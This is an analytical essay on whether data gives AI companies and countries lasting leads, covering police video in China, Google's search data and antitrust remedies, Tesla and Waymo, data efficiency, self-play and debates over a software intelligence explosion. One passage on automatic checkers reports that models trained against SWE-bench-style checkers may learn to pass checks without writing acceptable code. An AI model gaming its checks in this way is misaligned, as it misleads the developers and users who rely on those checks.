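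This seems most likely for skills that are hard to check. A program can check whether code runs faster or a proof is correct, so models can practise these skills on automatically scored tasks. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that models may surpass people at improving algorithms while a shortage of data holds them back in other practical work. Judging whether a legal argument or a treatment plan is good usually takes someone who knows the field. If that remains true, AI companies may need lawyers and doctors to write and grade examples even after they need few engineers.

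The artificial researchers also depend on data. They learned to program and reason partly from examples and practice tasks that skilled people made, so in a sense data has already replaced some researchers, because models learned those people's skills from it. But a company can benefit from that data without owning it, by paying to use a model that someone else has trained. How much research it gets done then depends on how much computing it can afford.

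## Has holding more data given companies or countries a lasting lead?

More data has sometimes given a lasting lead. Chinese facial recognition companies with access to more surveillance video later released more products, and Google has had the most search data and the most users for well over a decade. But users' habits seem to protect Google more than its data does. Tesla collects data from a huge fleet but wasn't the first company with driverless taxis, and China's huge online population didn't put it ahead in language models. Data helped most when rivals couldn't get it, when it suited the task, and when whoever held it already had enough chips and engineers.

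### Surveillance video and facial recognition in China

A facial recognition program learns from many images of the same faces at different angles. Chinese police forces have far more of these images than any company does, and a company can get access to them by winning a contract to analyse police video. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access also helps companies build products for private customers, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

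They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, 1,095 of which had won at least one government contract. Winners may simply be better companies, so the researchers compared winners of police contracts with one another:

1. They counted each company's software releases before and after its first police contract, using the official register of new software.
2. They called a contract data-rich if the local area had more newly bought surveillance cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.
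3. They compared the increase in releases after the two kinds of contract, adjusting for trends that affected all the companies.

Both groups gained the money, reputation and contacts that come with a police contract, so most of the remaining difference should come from the data.

| Additional products three years after the contract | With a data-scarce contract | Extra with a data-rich contract |
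|---|---|---|
| For private customers | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| For government | 5.6 | 2.9 |

The extra 1.9 commercial products (95% interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) equal 20% of what companies had released before their contracts. The gap was about one product after the first year and was widest at the end of the three-year window. But companies with data-scarce contracts also grew quickly, so the richer data accounts for only about a quarter of the increase at companies that had it.

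Companies with data-rich contracts were older and better funded, and had already released more software. These differences probably don't explain the result, because the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and adjusting for age, funding and earlier releases barely changed the estimate. Leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be especially valuable, also made little difference.

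One of the other checks is weaker than it looks. The researchers also compared police contracts with other government contracts, and argued that better companies were often on opposite sides of the two comparisons. As an example, a footnote says companies with data-rich police contracts had less capital than those with data-scarce ones. But the paper's main table shows $35 million for the data-rich group and $20 million for the data-scarce group.

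Beraja and colleagues also ran a rare test of whether data replaces a company's other strengths. They split the companies into a stronger and a weaker half by age, funding and earlier output, and found that data-rich contracts helped both halves by similar amounts. The weaker half should have gained more if data replaced experience and money, and the stronger half should have gained more if data were useful only alongside them. But every company in the comparison was good enough to win a police contract, so the result is weak evidence about companies without the necessary skills.

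Companies with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they learned to handle large datasets by working with them. That experience is harder for rivals to copy than a data file.

The study counts products but doesn't measure their accuracy or profits, and it identifies the ones for private customers with an automatic classifier whose median accuracy was only 72%. It also compares Chinese companies only with each other, not with foreign ones, so it can't show that the state's data contributed to China's leadership in AI, a plausible claim made in a summary on VoxChina. The researchers acknowledge that giving data to selected companies could even slow the industry as a whole if it discouraged new ones from entering.

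### Google's search data

Search engines use data on what people click to improve their results. If many people skip the first result and click on the third, the engine can move the third one up. Mehta (2025), the judge in the American government's antitrust case against Google, described Google's lead in this kind of data in *United States v. Google LLC*. Americans enter nine times as many queries on Google as on all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Of 3.7 million different phrases that people searched for on Google or Microsoft's Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes another of the court's comparisons, that Google collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in over 17 years.

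Google's lead has lasted, with its share of American searches rising from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020. But it is hard to tell how much of this came from data, because Google also paid phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine, more than $26 billion in 2021 alone. About half of American queries came through those defaults. The contracts brought Google more users, whose searches gave it more data, so its data lead was partly a result of its dominance. Judge Mehta ruled that the exclusive contracts were illegal, but also credited Google's success to thousands of skilled engineers and the best search engine in the industry.

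Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, estimated how Google's data would affect the quality of Bing's results. They tracked 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year, following them for a year as people began to search for them. They measured quality by how often users clicked on the top result. Because interest in a topic can fade for reasons unrelated to the search engine, they used only the changes in clicks that came from Bing changing its results.

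More searches improved the results, but each additional search helped less. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same amount. With Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise from 23.5% to an estimated 24.8%, or 13 more clicks per thousand searches. If Google has 16 times as much data as Bing, that gain comes from four doublings, each worth about a third of a percentage point.

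The team also ran an experiment with 2,354 people who searched the web on desktop computers. The table shows the results for those who normally used Google.

| Offer to Google users | Result |
|---|---|
| Choose a default search engine, with no payment | 1.2% chose Bing |
| $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then a free choice | 58% switched, and a third of them then chose to keep Bing |
| $10 to make Bing the default for two days | 81% accepted, and 46% of them were still using Bing two months later |

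Many people who tried Bing liked it more than they had expected, while others forgot to switch back or didn't bother. In the team's model of the market, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone had accurate beliefs about both search engines and faced no obstacles to switching. Its share would hardly change if Bing instead received all of Google's click data.

Data has little effect in the model partly because people don't seem very sensitive to the quality of search results. The researchers reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results for some of the people who had switched to it. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could be from zero to about 9 points.

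I trust the experiment more than the estimate of what the data is worth, which the team calls speculative. The estimate follows the same search terms over time, so it probably misses much of what a search engine learns from one query and applies to another. Google trains a ranking model called RankEmbed on 70 days of search logs to learn across queries in this way, and Mehta found that it particularly helps with unusual queries. The experiment left out mobile phones, where Google's lead in data is largest.

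The estimate is also for Bing, which already has a lot of data. According to the court's findings, smaller search engines would improve faster and faster with more data until diminishing returns set in. So data could help explain why so few companies compete with Google, even if it explains little of Google's lead over Bing.

### The order to share Google's data

The remedy in the Google case could eventually provide a better test. Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors a single snapshot of information about its search index, the database of web pages from which it picks results. Google must also give them data on what users searched for and clicked on, at least twice. For up to five years, these competitors can also buy search results from Google, for at most 40% of their queries in the first year and a shrinking share after that.

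Even with this data, a rival needs a lot of computing power and engineering. The snapshot lists web addresses and when Google last visited them, but not what the pages contain, so each rival has to collect and process the pages itself. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) points out that the order supplies only a small part of what a competitive search engine needs. The final judgment also covers AI companies. A company must show every year that it still plans to invest and compete (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States v. Google LLC*, 2025).

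The data-sharing order took effect in February 2026, but by May Google had not yet been required to provide any data because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies would qualify, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). Google has appealed and wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded. Judge Mehta refused to pause the order during the appeal because any sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*.

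In November the order's technical committee told the judge that Google could supply search results to AI companies while preventing them from using the results to support chatbot answers (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The appeals court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

The European Commission went further in July 2026. It specified which query, click, view and ranking data Google must share under the Digital Markets Act, including with AI services that search the web. It had found that few competitors used Google's existing data offer because it lacked detail and had restrictive conditions. Google has appealed that decision too, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). If either order survives, researchers could compare rivals' results before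 and after they receive the data. If Allcott's team is right, Bing will improve slightly and keep about the same market share.

### Tesla's fleet and Waymo's sensors

Data seems especially important for self-driving cars, because dangerous situations are rare and a larger fleet meets more of them. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras that can send back recordings. By the end of 2025, its customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with its most advanced driver-assistance software, with a person ready to take over. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, roughly a fiftieth of Tesla's total.

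Yet Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, while Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee supervising in each car. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Tesla's figures from customers' cars aren't comparable, because a human driver can prevent a crash that the software would have caused.

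Waymo made up for its smaller fleet, which gave it less driving data, partly with better equipment and engineering. Its cars carry lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras, and they use detailed maps of each city. Tesla relies on cameras, so its software has to learn from examples to judge distances that lidar measures directly. Tesla still needed chips despite having more data, and in 2024 it built a training cluster with about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

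By 2025, Tesla had about fifty times as many miles of driving data as Waymo but did not lead in driverless service. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Waymo started earlier and chose to master a few cities first, while Tesla wanted a cheaper system that could drive almost anywhere. Tesla's data could still prove more valuable if its approach lets it expand faster.

### Why China's app users didn't produce a lead in language models

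Even Google's search data was of limited use for language models. According to Judge Mehta, Google considered using search and click data to pretrain its Gemini models, but decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. He found little evidence that this data made Gemini's answers better than those of rival chatbots, and excluded the data used to train Gemini from the data-sharing order. Google's index of web pages is more useful, because a chatbot can look up recent information in it before answering.

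China's payment and delivery records have the same problem. They can help an app predict what a customer will order, but language models learn mostly from general text.

In a 2019 piece for MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's research arm, Matt Sheehan explained why counting users was misleading and divided data into five dimensions. The table's last column applies them to language models, which Sheehan wasn't writing about.

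| Dimension | Meaning | Chinese app data as training material for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users and recorded events | Very large, but much of it isn't text |
| Depth | How many sides of a person's behaviour it covers | Good for predicting purchases, of little use for explaining chemistry |
| Quality | How accurate and well organised it is | Chat messages teach less than textbooks or working code |
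| Diversity | How varied the users and events are | Mostly people in one country |
| Access | Who is able to use it | Each company holds its own, and private messages raise privacy problems |

Ding's index used a count of mobile users, which captured only the first of these. Depth may matter most for a product that recommends restaurants, and China's apps had plenty of it. Quality and diversity matter more for a general language model, and much of the best material is in English. Chinese pages make up only about 5% of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers use, while English pages make up more than 40%. UltraFineWeb, the filtered corpus that did best in Patel and Han's experiment, came from a Chinese team, but it has about a trillion tokens of English and only 120 billion of Chinese.

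Chinese developers can download the same English text as everyone else, so a lack of Chinese text doesn't hold them back much. But this shared access also means that China's population gives them little data that their rivals lack.

A shortage of good chips probably explains part of China's lag behind American models, so a comparison within China is more informative. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and had no large consumer business when it trained the model behind R1. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Baidu had far more user data. DeepSeek still competed with them, which suggests that user data was not decisive. Alibaba, which does have a large user base, has also built some of China's best models, so having many users doesn't prevent a company from building strong ones.

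### China's programmes to create better data

The Chinese government now puts more emphasis on making data useful. In 2023 it set up the National Data Administration, which encourages companies and public bodies to organise and share their records. The agency's head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that China had built more than 35,000 "high-quality datasets" totalling over 400 petabytes.

The size of that collection is a poor guide to how much it would help a language model. At about four bytes per token, the 35 trillion tokens that trained Meituan's LongCat would take up 140 terabytes, and the collection's 400 petabytes is nearly 3,000 times that. Most of it is therefore probably images, video and measurements rather than text. It may help hospitals and factories build specialised models, and foreign rivals can't obtain such data as easily as web pages. The total doesn't show how much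 of the data developers use, or whether it improves their models.

Robotics may suit this approach better. The web has trillions of words but very few recordings of the forces and movements a robot needs to fold a shirt, so someone has to produce them. In January 2025 a state-backed centre in Shanghai opened a training site for more than 100 humanoid robots, where people guide the machines through tasks and record the results. Such data matches the task and isn't freely available.

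But other countries can build training sites too, and simulations can replace some of the recordings. Movements recorded on one robot may also be little use for another with different hands or joints. A lead would therefore depend on producing useful recordings faster or more cheaply than others, which takes robots, people to guide them, engineers and chips.

### When data produced a lead

| Case | Could rivals get similar data? | Did it suit the task? | Did the holder have chips and engineers? | Result |
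|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police video in China | Only with a similar contract | Yes | Most winners were established companies | More products for at least three years |
| Google's search data | Not on the same scale | Yes | Yes | A long lead, with much help from habits and contracts |
| Tesla's recordings | Not on the same scale | Partly | Yes | Waymo was first with driverless taxis |
| Chinese app data for language models | Mostly not | Poorly | Plenty of engineers, fewer good chips | No lead |

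Tesla and the Chinese app companies also had exclusive data, so exclusivity alone was clearly not enough for a lasting lead. Police video helped more than app data mainly because it suited its task better. Tesla is the hardest case to explain this way, because its recordings at least showed real roads and it also had chips and engineers. A rival with less data can still win by choosing an approach that needs less of it, as Waymo did with lidar and maps.

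## If algorithms need less data, do data advantages disappear?

Only some data advantages would disappear. An algorithm that learns from less data lets a small company get results that once required a huge dataset. It also improves results for companies with huge datasets, so a leader that adopts the same algorithm usually stays ahead. The lead stops mattering once the follower's product is good enough for customers. A data advantage is most likely to last when rivals have no examples of what the data covers, because an algorithm can't learn from examples it doesn't have.

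### Who gains from a better algorithm

Data efficiency is how little data a learning method needs to reach a given performance. Higher efficiency would seem to help companies with less data. If a program can learn to spot tumours from 10,000 scans instead of a million, a start-up can get enough scans from a few hospitals, and the company that spent years collecting a million loses its advantage.

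In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) found the idea that data advantages disappear when algorithms need less data only partly correct. They distinguished two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance takes less data, so more companies can do it. The performance effect is that a given amount of data produces better performance, which helps every company, including the leader.

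The leader may even gain more, because better performance is worth more to a company that already has customers and products. Tucker and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that makes people use a service 5% more. A service with 100 million users gains a hundred times as much from that algorithm as a service with one million. The companies with the most data often have the most users too.

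In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied the same reasoning to spending on compute. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, so almost anyone could now afford it. But the biggest spenders could also train better models for the same money, and Pilz and colleagues expect their models to keep gaining new abilities first.

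### A leader with ten times the data

Suppose that a system's error, the share of tasks it gets wrong, follows this formula:

error = (e × n)^−0.37

Here n is the amount of data and e is the algorithm's efficiency. The exponent is about the same as the data exponent in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The follower has 1,000 units of data, the leader has 10,000, and both use the same algorithm.

| Efficiency (e) | Follower's error | Leader's error | Gap | Tasks in a row without a mistake (follower, leader) |
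|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 3.3% | 4.5 points | 12, 29 |
| 10 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 1.9 points | 29, 70 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8 points | 70, 165 |

A tenfold gain in data efficiency brings a follower with a tenth of the leader's data to the leader's previous error rate, but the same gain improves the leader too. The follower always makes about 2.3 times as many mistakes as the leader (10^0.37), because the efficiency factor e applies to both and cancels out of the ratio of their errors. The absolute gap between their error rates shrinks by a factor of about 2.3 with each tenfold gain.

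The last column comes from a formula in Tucker and colleagues' paper. If a system gets each task right with probability p, it completes an average of p/(1 − p) tasks before its first mistake. By this measure the gap grows from 17 tasks to 41 and then to 95. A difference of 0.8 points hardly matters for an app that sorts holiday photos, but the leader's longer runs could be worth a lot for a system that has to work unattended for hours.

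The outcome also depends on how good a product must be before customers will buy it. Suppose they will buy anything with an error below 5%. At the old efficiency only the leader can sell, but after a tenfold gain both companies can, so the data advantage is gone. If customers insist on an error below 2%, neither company can sell at first, and the same tenfold gain gives the leader a monopoly. Self-driving cars may be an example of the second case, since few people would buy one that was nearly safe enough.

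The monopoly may not last. To get below 2%, the leader needs efficiency to rise by a factor of 3.9 and the follower by a factor of 39. At any threshold, the follower needs ten times the leader's efficiency gain. If efficiency doubled every year, the leader would reach each threshold about 3.3 years before the follower. If it rose tenfold every year, the lead would be one year. Faster progress in algorithms therefore shortens how long a data lead is useful, but the leader still reaches each threshold first.

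Where only the best product wins, more efficient algorithms don't remove the leader's advantage, because the leader still has the best product. Pilz and colleagues mention trading and law, where AI systems may compete directly and a tiny advantage could decide who gets the money. They add that a company may keep its customers after losing its technical lead because of habit and economies of scale, as Google may have done in search. Catching up is easier when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and few users would notice further improvement.

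### When everyone gets the same extra data

The formula treats better efficiency as a multiplier, as if every company had ten times as much data. Tucker and colleagues also consider a version in which everyone receives the same fixed amount of extra data. That version fits a public model that anyone can download and adapt, or a shared simulator.

In the example, if both developers receive 9,000 extra units, the follower reaches the leader's old position, with an error of 3.3%, while the leader has 19,000 units and an error of 2.6%. The follower then makes 1.27 times as many mistakes as the leader, down from 2.3 times. Shared data shrinks a lead far more than a better algorithm does, which may be one reason large private text collections have done little to protect leads in language models. Newcomers can download models that already contain much of what they need.

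Efficiency also affects how much a company should pay for more data. Tucker and colleagues argue that the multiplier makes each additional piece of data more valuable, but in this example that is true only for some measures of performance. Doubling the follower's data lowers its error by 1.8 points at the old efficiency and by 0.7 points after a tenfold gain, so extra data becomes less useful when measured by error. But the same doubling adds about 4 tasks to its average run at the old efficiency and 9 at the new one. Companies that sell reliability could end up buying more data as their algorithms improve.

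All of this assumes that both companies have the same algorithm and enough chips to use it. A follower that made the tenfold discovery and kept it secret would catch up with the leader. Pilz and colleagues think leaders are more likely to make such discoveries, because they employ many talented researchers, and a secret discovery by the leader would widen the gap.

### AlphaGo Zero and data from self-play

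A system that produces its own examples may need no human data at all. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and improved by playing against itself:

1. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win.
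2. A search program used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone.
3. The program played the game to the end, and the rules determined the winner.
4. DeepMind trained the network to predict both the search program's moves and the winner, then repeated the process with the improved network.

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by playing nearly five million games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A large archive of human games had been an advantage two years earlier, but it was no longer necessary.

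Its successor, AlphaZero, mastered chess in four hours, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. DeepMind replaced human data with games generated on about 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

Games suit this method because their rules are complete and it is always clear who won. A program can practise as fast as its chips allow, without waiting for real-world events.

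### Practice tasks for language models

Language models now learn in a similar way from mathematics, programming and other work that software can check. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce synthetic data, because the model learns to predict its own successful attempts much as it learned to predict text from the web. The model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times.

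The model has to succeed occasionally for this to work. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the developer needs about a hundred attempts to get one good example. If studying some solutions by human experts raises the model's success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred, those solutions cut the compute needed per good example by a factor of 10,000. Chips can replace human examples for skills a model nearly has, but for unfamiliar skills the compute required soon becomes impractical. This is why, as Patel notes, data companies still recruit specialists for jobs as narrow as turning old files into polished Word documents.

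People also have to design the tasks. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, relays a description of this work from Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers. One engineer typically spends a week on an environment that corrects a single weakness noticed in a leading model. At that rate, 10,000 environments would take one engineer nearly 200 years. Peter McIntyre, who runs another such company, Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that human expertise is the main limit. His company needs people skilled at attacking AI systems to design tasks that teach models to resist attacks, and the supply of such people is limited.

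Checkers can be wrong too. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic checker accepted in SWE-bench, a test in which models repair real software. A model trained against such a checker may learn to pass its checks without learning to write acceptable code, and more compute would only make it better at passing them.

A company that generates its own data still needs chips, as well as people who can design tasks and tell good work from bad. Transformer cites guesses that about 20% of AI companies' compute goes into generating data. If those guesses are right, part of these companies' spending on chips is also spending on data.

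### Simulated and real robots

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens. Potter (2026) says in *How to Train Your Robot* that robotics has no equivalent public supply of recorded movements. These recordings usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, as at the training site in Shanghai. Each hour of recording requires both a robot and a person. The person often can't feel what the robot is touching, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful.

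Simulation avoids much of this work. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube with the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated practice. Tucker and colleagues cite that project as an example of a method that needs less real-world data but more compute and upfront investment in the simulator. Engineers have to model friction, soft materials and worn joints well enough for skills learned in simulation to work on a real machine.

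Self-driving cars show how much slower learning is when simulation isn't enough. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that developers used a cycle of practice and improvement similar to AlphaZero's. It took decades instead of hours, because testing each version on real roads takes time and puts people at risk. Anyone with enough chips could have generated AlphaZero's games, but companies with cars on the road still have an advantage in collecting driving data.

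### The gap between people and machines

The main reason to expect much more data-efficient algorithms is that people learn from far less data than AI models do. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 200 trillion is close to a million times as much. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting everything the teenager saw in the previous 16 years.

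People disagree about how much of this gap is real, and three objections come up most often.

A baby's brain isn't blank, so perhaps evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while leading models take up terabytes. The genome could contain a very good learning method, but not a trained model's parameters.

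Counting sight, sound and touch as well as words raises the total a child takes in to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by Patel's estimate, which removes most of the gap with the smaller training sets. But people born blind or deaf grow up just as intelligent, so most of that extra data can't be essential.

**Size.** Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, perhaps twenty times the number of parameters in a leading model. But in the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model needs at least about a seventh as much data as a compute-optimal one. A sevenfold reduction is far too small to explain a gap of 50,000 times or more, unless the formula fails for models as large as the brain.

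Prior knowledge probably explains more than any of these. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues asked people to play a simple video game, then disguised its ladders, enemies and other objects. Completion time rose from less than two minutes to more than twenty. Much of the players' apparent speed at learning had come from what they already knew about objects and danger. A trained language model can also learn an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its instructions, so comparing an educated adult with an untrained network exaggerates the difference in how much data each needs.

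Still, prior knowledge can't explain the whole gap. Patel notes that even fully pretrained models need examples from large numbers of experts for each new skill, whereas a programmer who knows several languages doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another. The true gap is probably much smaller than a millionfold, but still very large.

### Flapping Airplanes and other attempts to close the gap

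Several new companies are trying to close the gap in data efficiency between people and AI models. Asher Spector, Ben Spector and Aidan Smith founded one of them, Flapping Airplanes, in San Francisco in late 2025. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to a million times as data-efficient as current models. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, it raised $180 million in January 2026 to look for fundamentally different training methods, possibly without gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, has a more modest goal of building models that need a hundredth of the data.

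Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that by October the company had raised another $1 billion and was worth four times as much as in January. It had no product on sale, so the higher valuation reflects investors' hopes more than proven results. Although it was founded to reduce the amount of data AI needs, the company had also started writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector said the company's basic idea was that demand for AI would outgrow the supply of both chips and data, and that getting 10% more out of each chip would be very valuable.

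Public contests give some idea of how fast the field is moving. In the smallest category of BabyLM, entrants train a language model on at most 10 million words, about what a person encounters in ten months at Patel's rate. The model may see at most 100 million words, including repeats. In September 2026, a model from Zhejiang University had the highest score. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that an AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research for it, from reading the literature to running the experiments. The system's first model scored 42.02 and its improved version 42.25, while the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80.

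These improvements are small. The score averages nine very different measures, so it can't be converted into a data saving, but on one test of everyday physical knowledge the leading entries did barely better than guessing. The limit on repeating data also rules out methods that use much more compute to make up for less data, such as those that gave roughly fivefold data savings in experiments by Kim's team and Q Labs. Even a fivefold saving is tiny compared with the gap between how much data models and humans need.

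Larger gains are possible in narrow settings. In 2024 the program EfficientZero V2 beat typical human scores on more than half of a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It built a model of each game, used the model to plan ahead, and reused old experience many times. This took much more computation for each minute of real play, so the developers again used chips to make up for having less data.

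No one knows how far efficiency could rise beyond the human level. One estimate based on the Chinchilla formula implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. James Tillman gives reasons to doubt this estimate in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). The formula describes one family of models, so applying it to brains is questionable.

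A breakthrough as large as Flapping Airplanes hopes for would matter even if everyone got it. In the example above, if efficiency rose 100,000-fold, the follower would make one mistake in about 900 tasks and the leader one in about 2,100. The ratio between their error rates would be unchanged, but both would be good enough for many products.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

Tom Davidson, also of Forethought, asks whether a shortage of data could stop AI systems from rapidly improving themselves. He expects them eventually to do AI research well enough to speed up their own development without additional chips, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he distinguishes three kinds of shortage, crediting the distinction to Herbie Bradley:

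- **Quantity** is more data like the data a company already has, such as extra encyclopedia articles.
- **Quality** is data that shows the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to harder problems.
- **Coverage** is data about skills and knowledge that are missing altogether, such as the steps an analyst takes to build a financial model when the company has seen only finished ones.

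Davidson thinks the quantity of data matters least. Better software achieves the same performance with less compute and less data, so improving it doesn't require ever more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

Improving data quality is harder. Developers have mostly done it by filtering out poor text and paying skilled people to produce examples. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. That approach stops working once a model is better than the people it learns from. The model then has to produce better examples itself, by thinking for longer or practising on difficult tasks with checkable answers.

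Today's models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a new method, no such material would exist yet, and models that learn slowly from small amounts of data might understand their own inventions poorly.

Davidson expects these problems to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. The second and third columns of the table contain his example. The last column and the bottom row, which are not his, show what happens if each step also requires a fixed wait for data from the outside world.

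| Step | No shortage of data | Every step takes 50% longer | Every step needs a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human level to somewhat above it | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 1 month | 1.5 months | 4 months |
| A further step | 1 week | 1.5 weeks | About 3.25 months |

The argument depends on what kind of delay a shortage of data causes. If the shortage lengthens every step by the same proportion, each step is still four times as fast as the one before. If it adds a fixed three-month wait to each step, the steps get shorter at first but never take less than three months, and the acceleration fades. The argument also fails if the shortage gets worse fast enough. In Davidson's example, a slowdown that grew more than fourfold from one step to the next would cancel the acceleration.

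Davidson admits another weakness in forecasts of rapid self-improvement. They extrapolate from past efficiency gains, and a large part of those gains may have come from better data, as Patel and Han's experiment suggests for small models. If AI systems can't keep improving data at the old rate, the forecasts are too optimistic. Davidson guesses that data problems would at most roughly double the time the process takes.

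In September, Davidson worried that algorithms that work well only with more compute could plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion. By November he considered them a small obstacle. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that the size of the effect depends on how AI companies measure their own progress, which he has to guess.

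### Data that doesn't exist yet

The best objection is in Reed's essay, published four months before Davidson's. Reed argues that the data needed for most kinds of work doesn't exist, and that efficiency can't help a program learn from nothing. The formula for the leader and follower gives the same result, because e × n is zero when n is zero, however large e becomes.

The web contains a lot of writing about negotiation, management and surgery, but few complete records of people doing them. Reed compares learning such work from text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code on the web is the work itself. Reed doubts that simulation can supply the missing records. Nobody knows whether customers will like a product until it is on sale, so a company has to deploy its systems and wait for the results.

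Davidson answers that learning methods carry over to new fields even when trained models don't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. AI systems could develop a very efficient method on digital tasks and then need only a modest amount of real experience. He calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience.

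That reply is convincing for common jobs, where many people do similar things and the results appear quickly. It is weaker for work whose results take years. After four months, even a thousand recordings of executives would not show which of their decisions were good. Reed's objection is weaker for AI research, where the companies can watch the work in their own offices and often check the results on their own chips.

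Even there, some skills may be hard to learn from a few examples. A reader of Forethought objected that good research judgment has to be relearned as the field changes, which requires human-level data efficiency. If so, AI systems might need that efficiency before they could speed up their own progress, rather than gaining it as a result. Davidson thinks people could make the judgment calls in the meantime, while the AI systems did everything else.

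### Which data advantages would fade

Large collections of ordinary text would lose the most value. Most developers can already download similar text, and if models needed only a hundredth of the data, LongCat would need 350 billion tokens instead of 35 trillion, an amount many companies could find. Once nearly everyone has enough, a collection a hundred times larger would help only on tasks where models still make many mistakes.

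Some data about the physical world is scarce today but would also lose value, because the cost of collecting data protects a leader only while everyone needs a lot of it. If a robot could learn to fold shirts from 20 hours of recordings, any company could make those recordings in a week, and a warehouse full of people steering robots would no longer be an advantage.

A larger dataset still helps with rare events. If something happens once in 100 million miles of driving, a fleet that has driven a billion miles has probably recorded it about ten times, while one that has driven ten million miles has most likely never recorded it. A more efficient algorithm may need only one recording, but the smaller fleet probably has none. A simulator can add such events if its designers think of them. Tucker and colleagues warn that a company that gets good results from a small dataset may also have too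 few unusual cases to discover where its system fails.

The advantage from private data could last longest. Nobody can recreate a hospital's patient histories or a chip factory's records of what went wrong over ten years, and better algorithms make this data more useful to whoever has it. Reed thinks the holders of such data have far more power than they realise, particularly in Europe, which has a great deal of science and industry but few leading AI developers.

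Data holders might sell their data. Davidson expects AI companies to offer more than the data could ever earn for its owner, or to train a separate model that only the owner may use. But a deal can fail even when it would benefit everyone. In his example, three companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the company that holds out takes $4 of it. Each company would rather hold out for $4 than accept $3, an equal share of the $9. None wants to sell first, because the first two sellers could be left with $1 between them.

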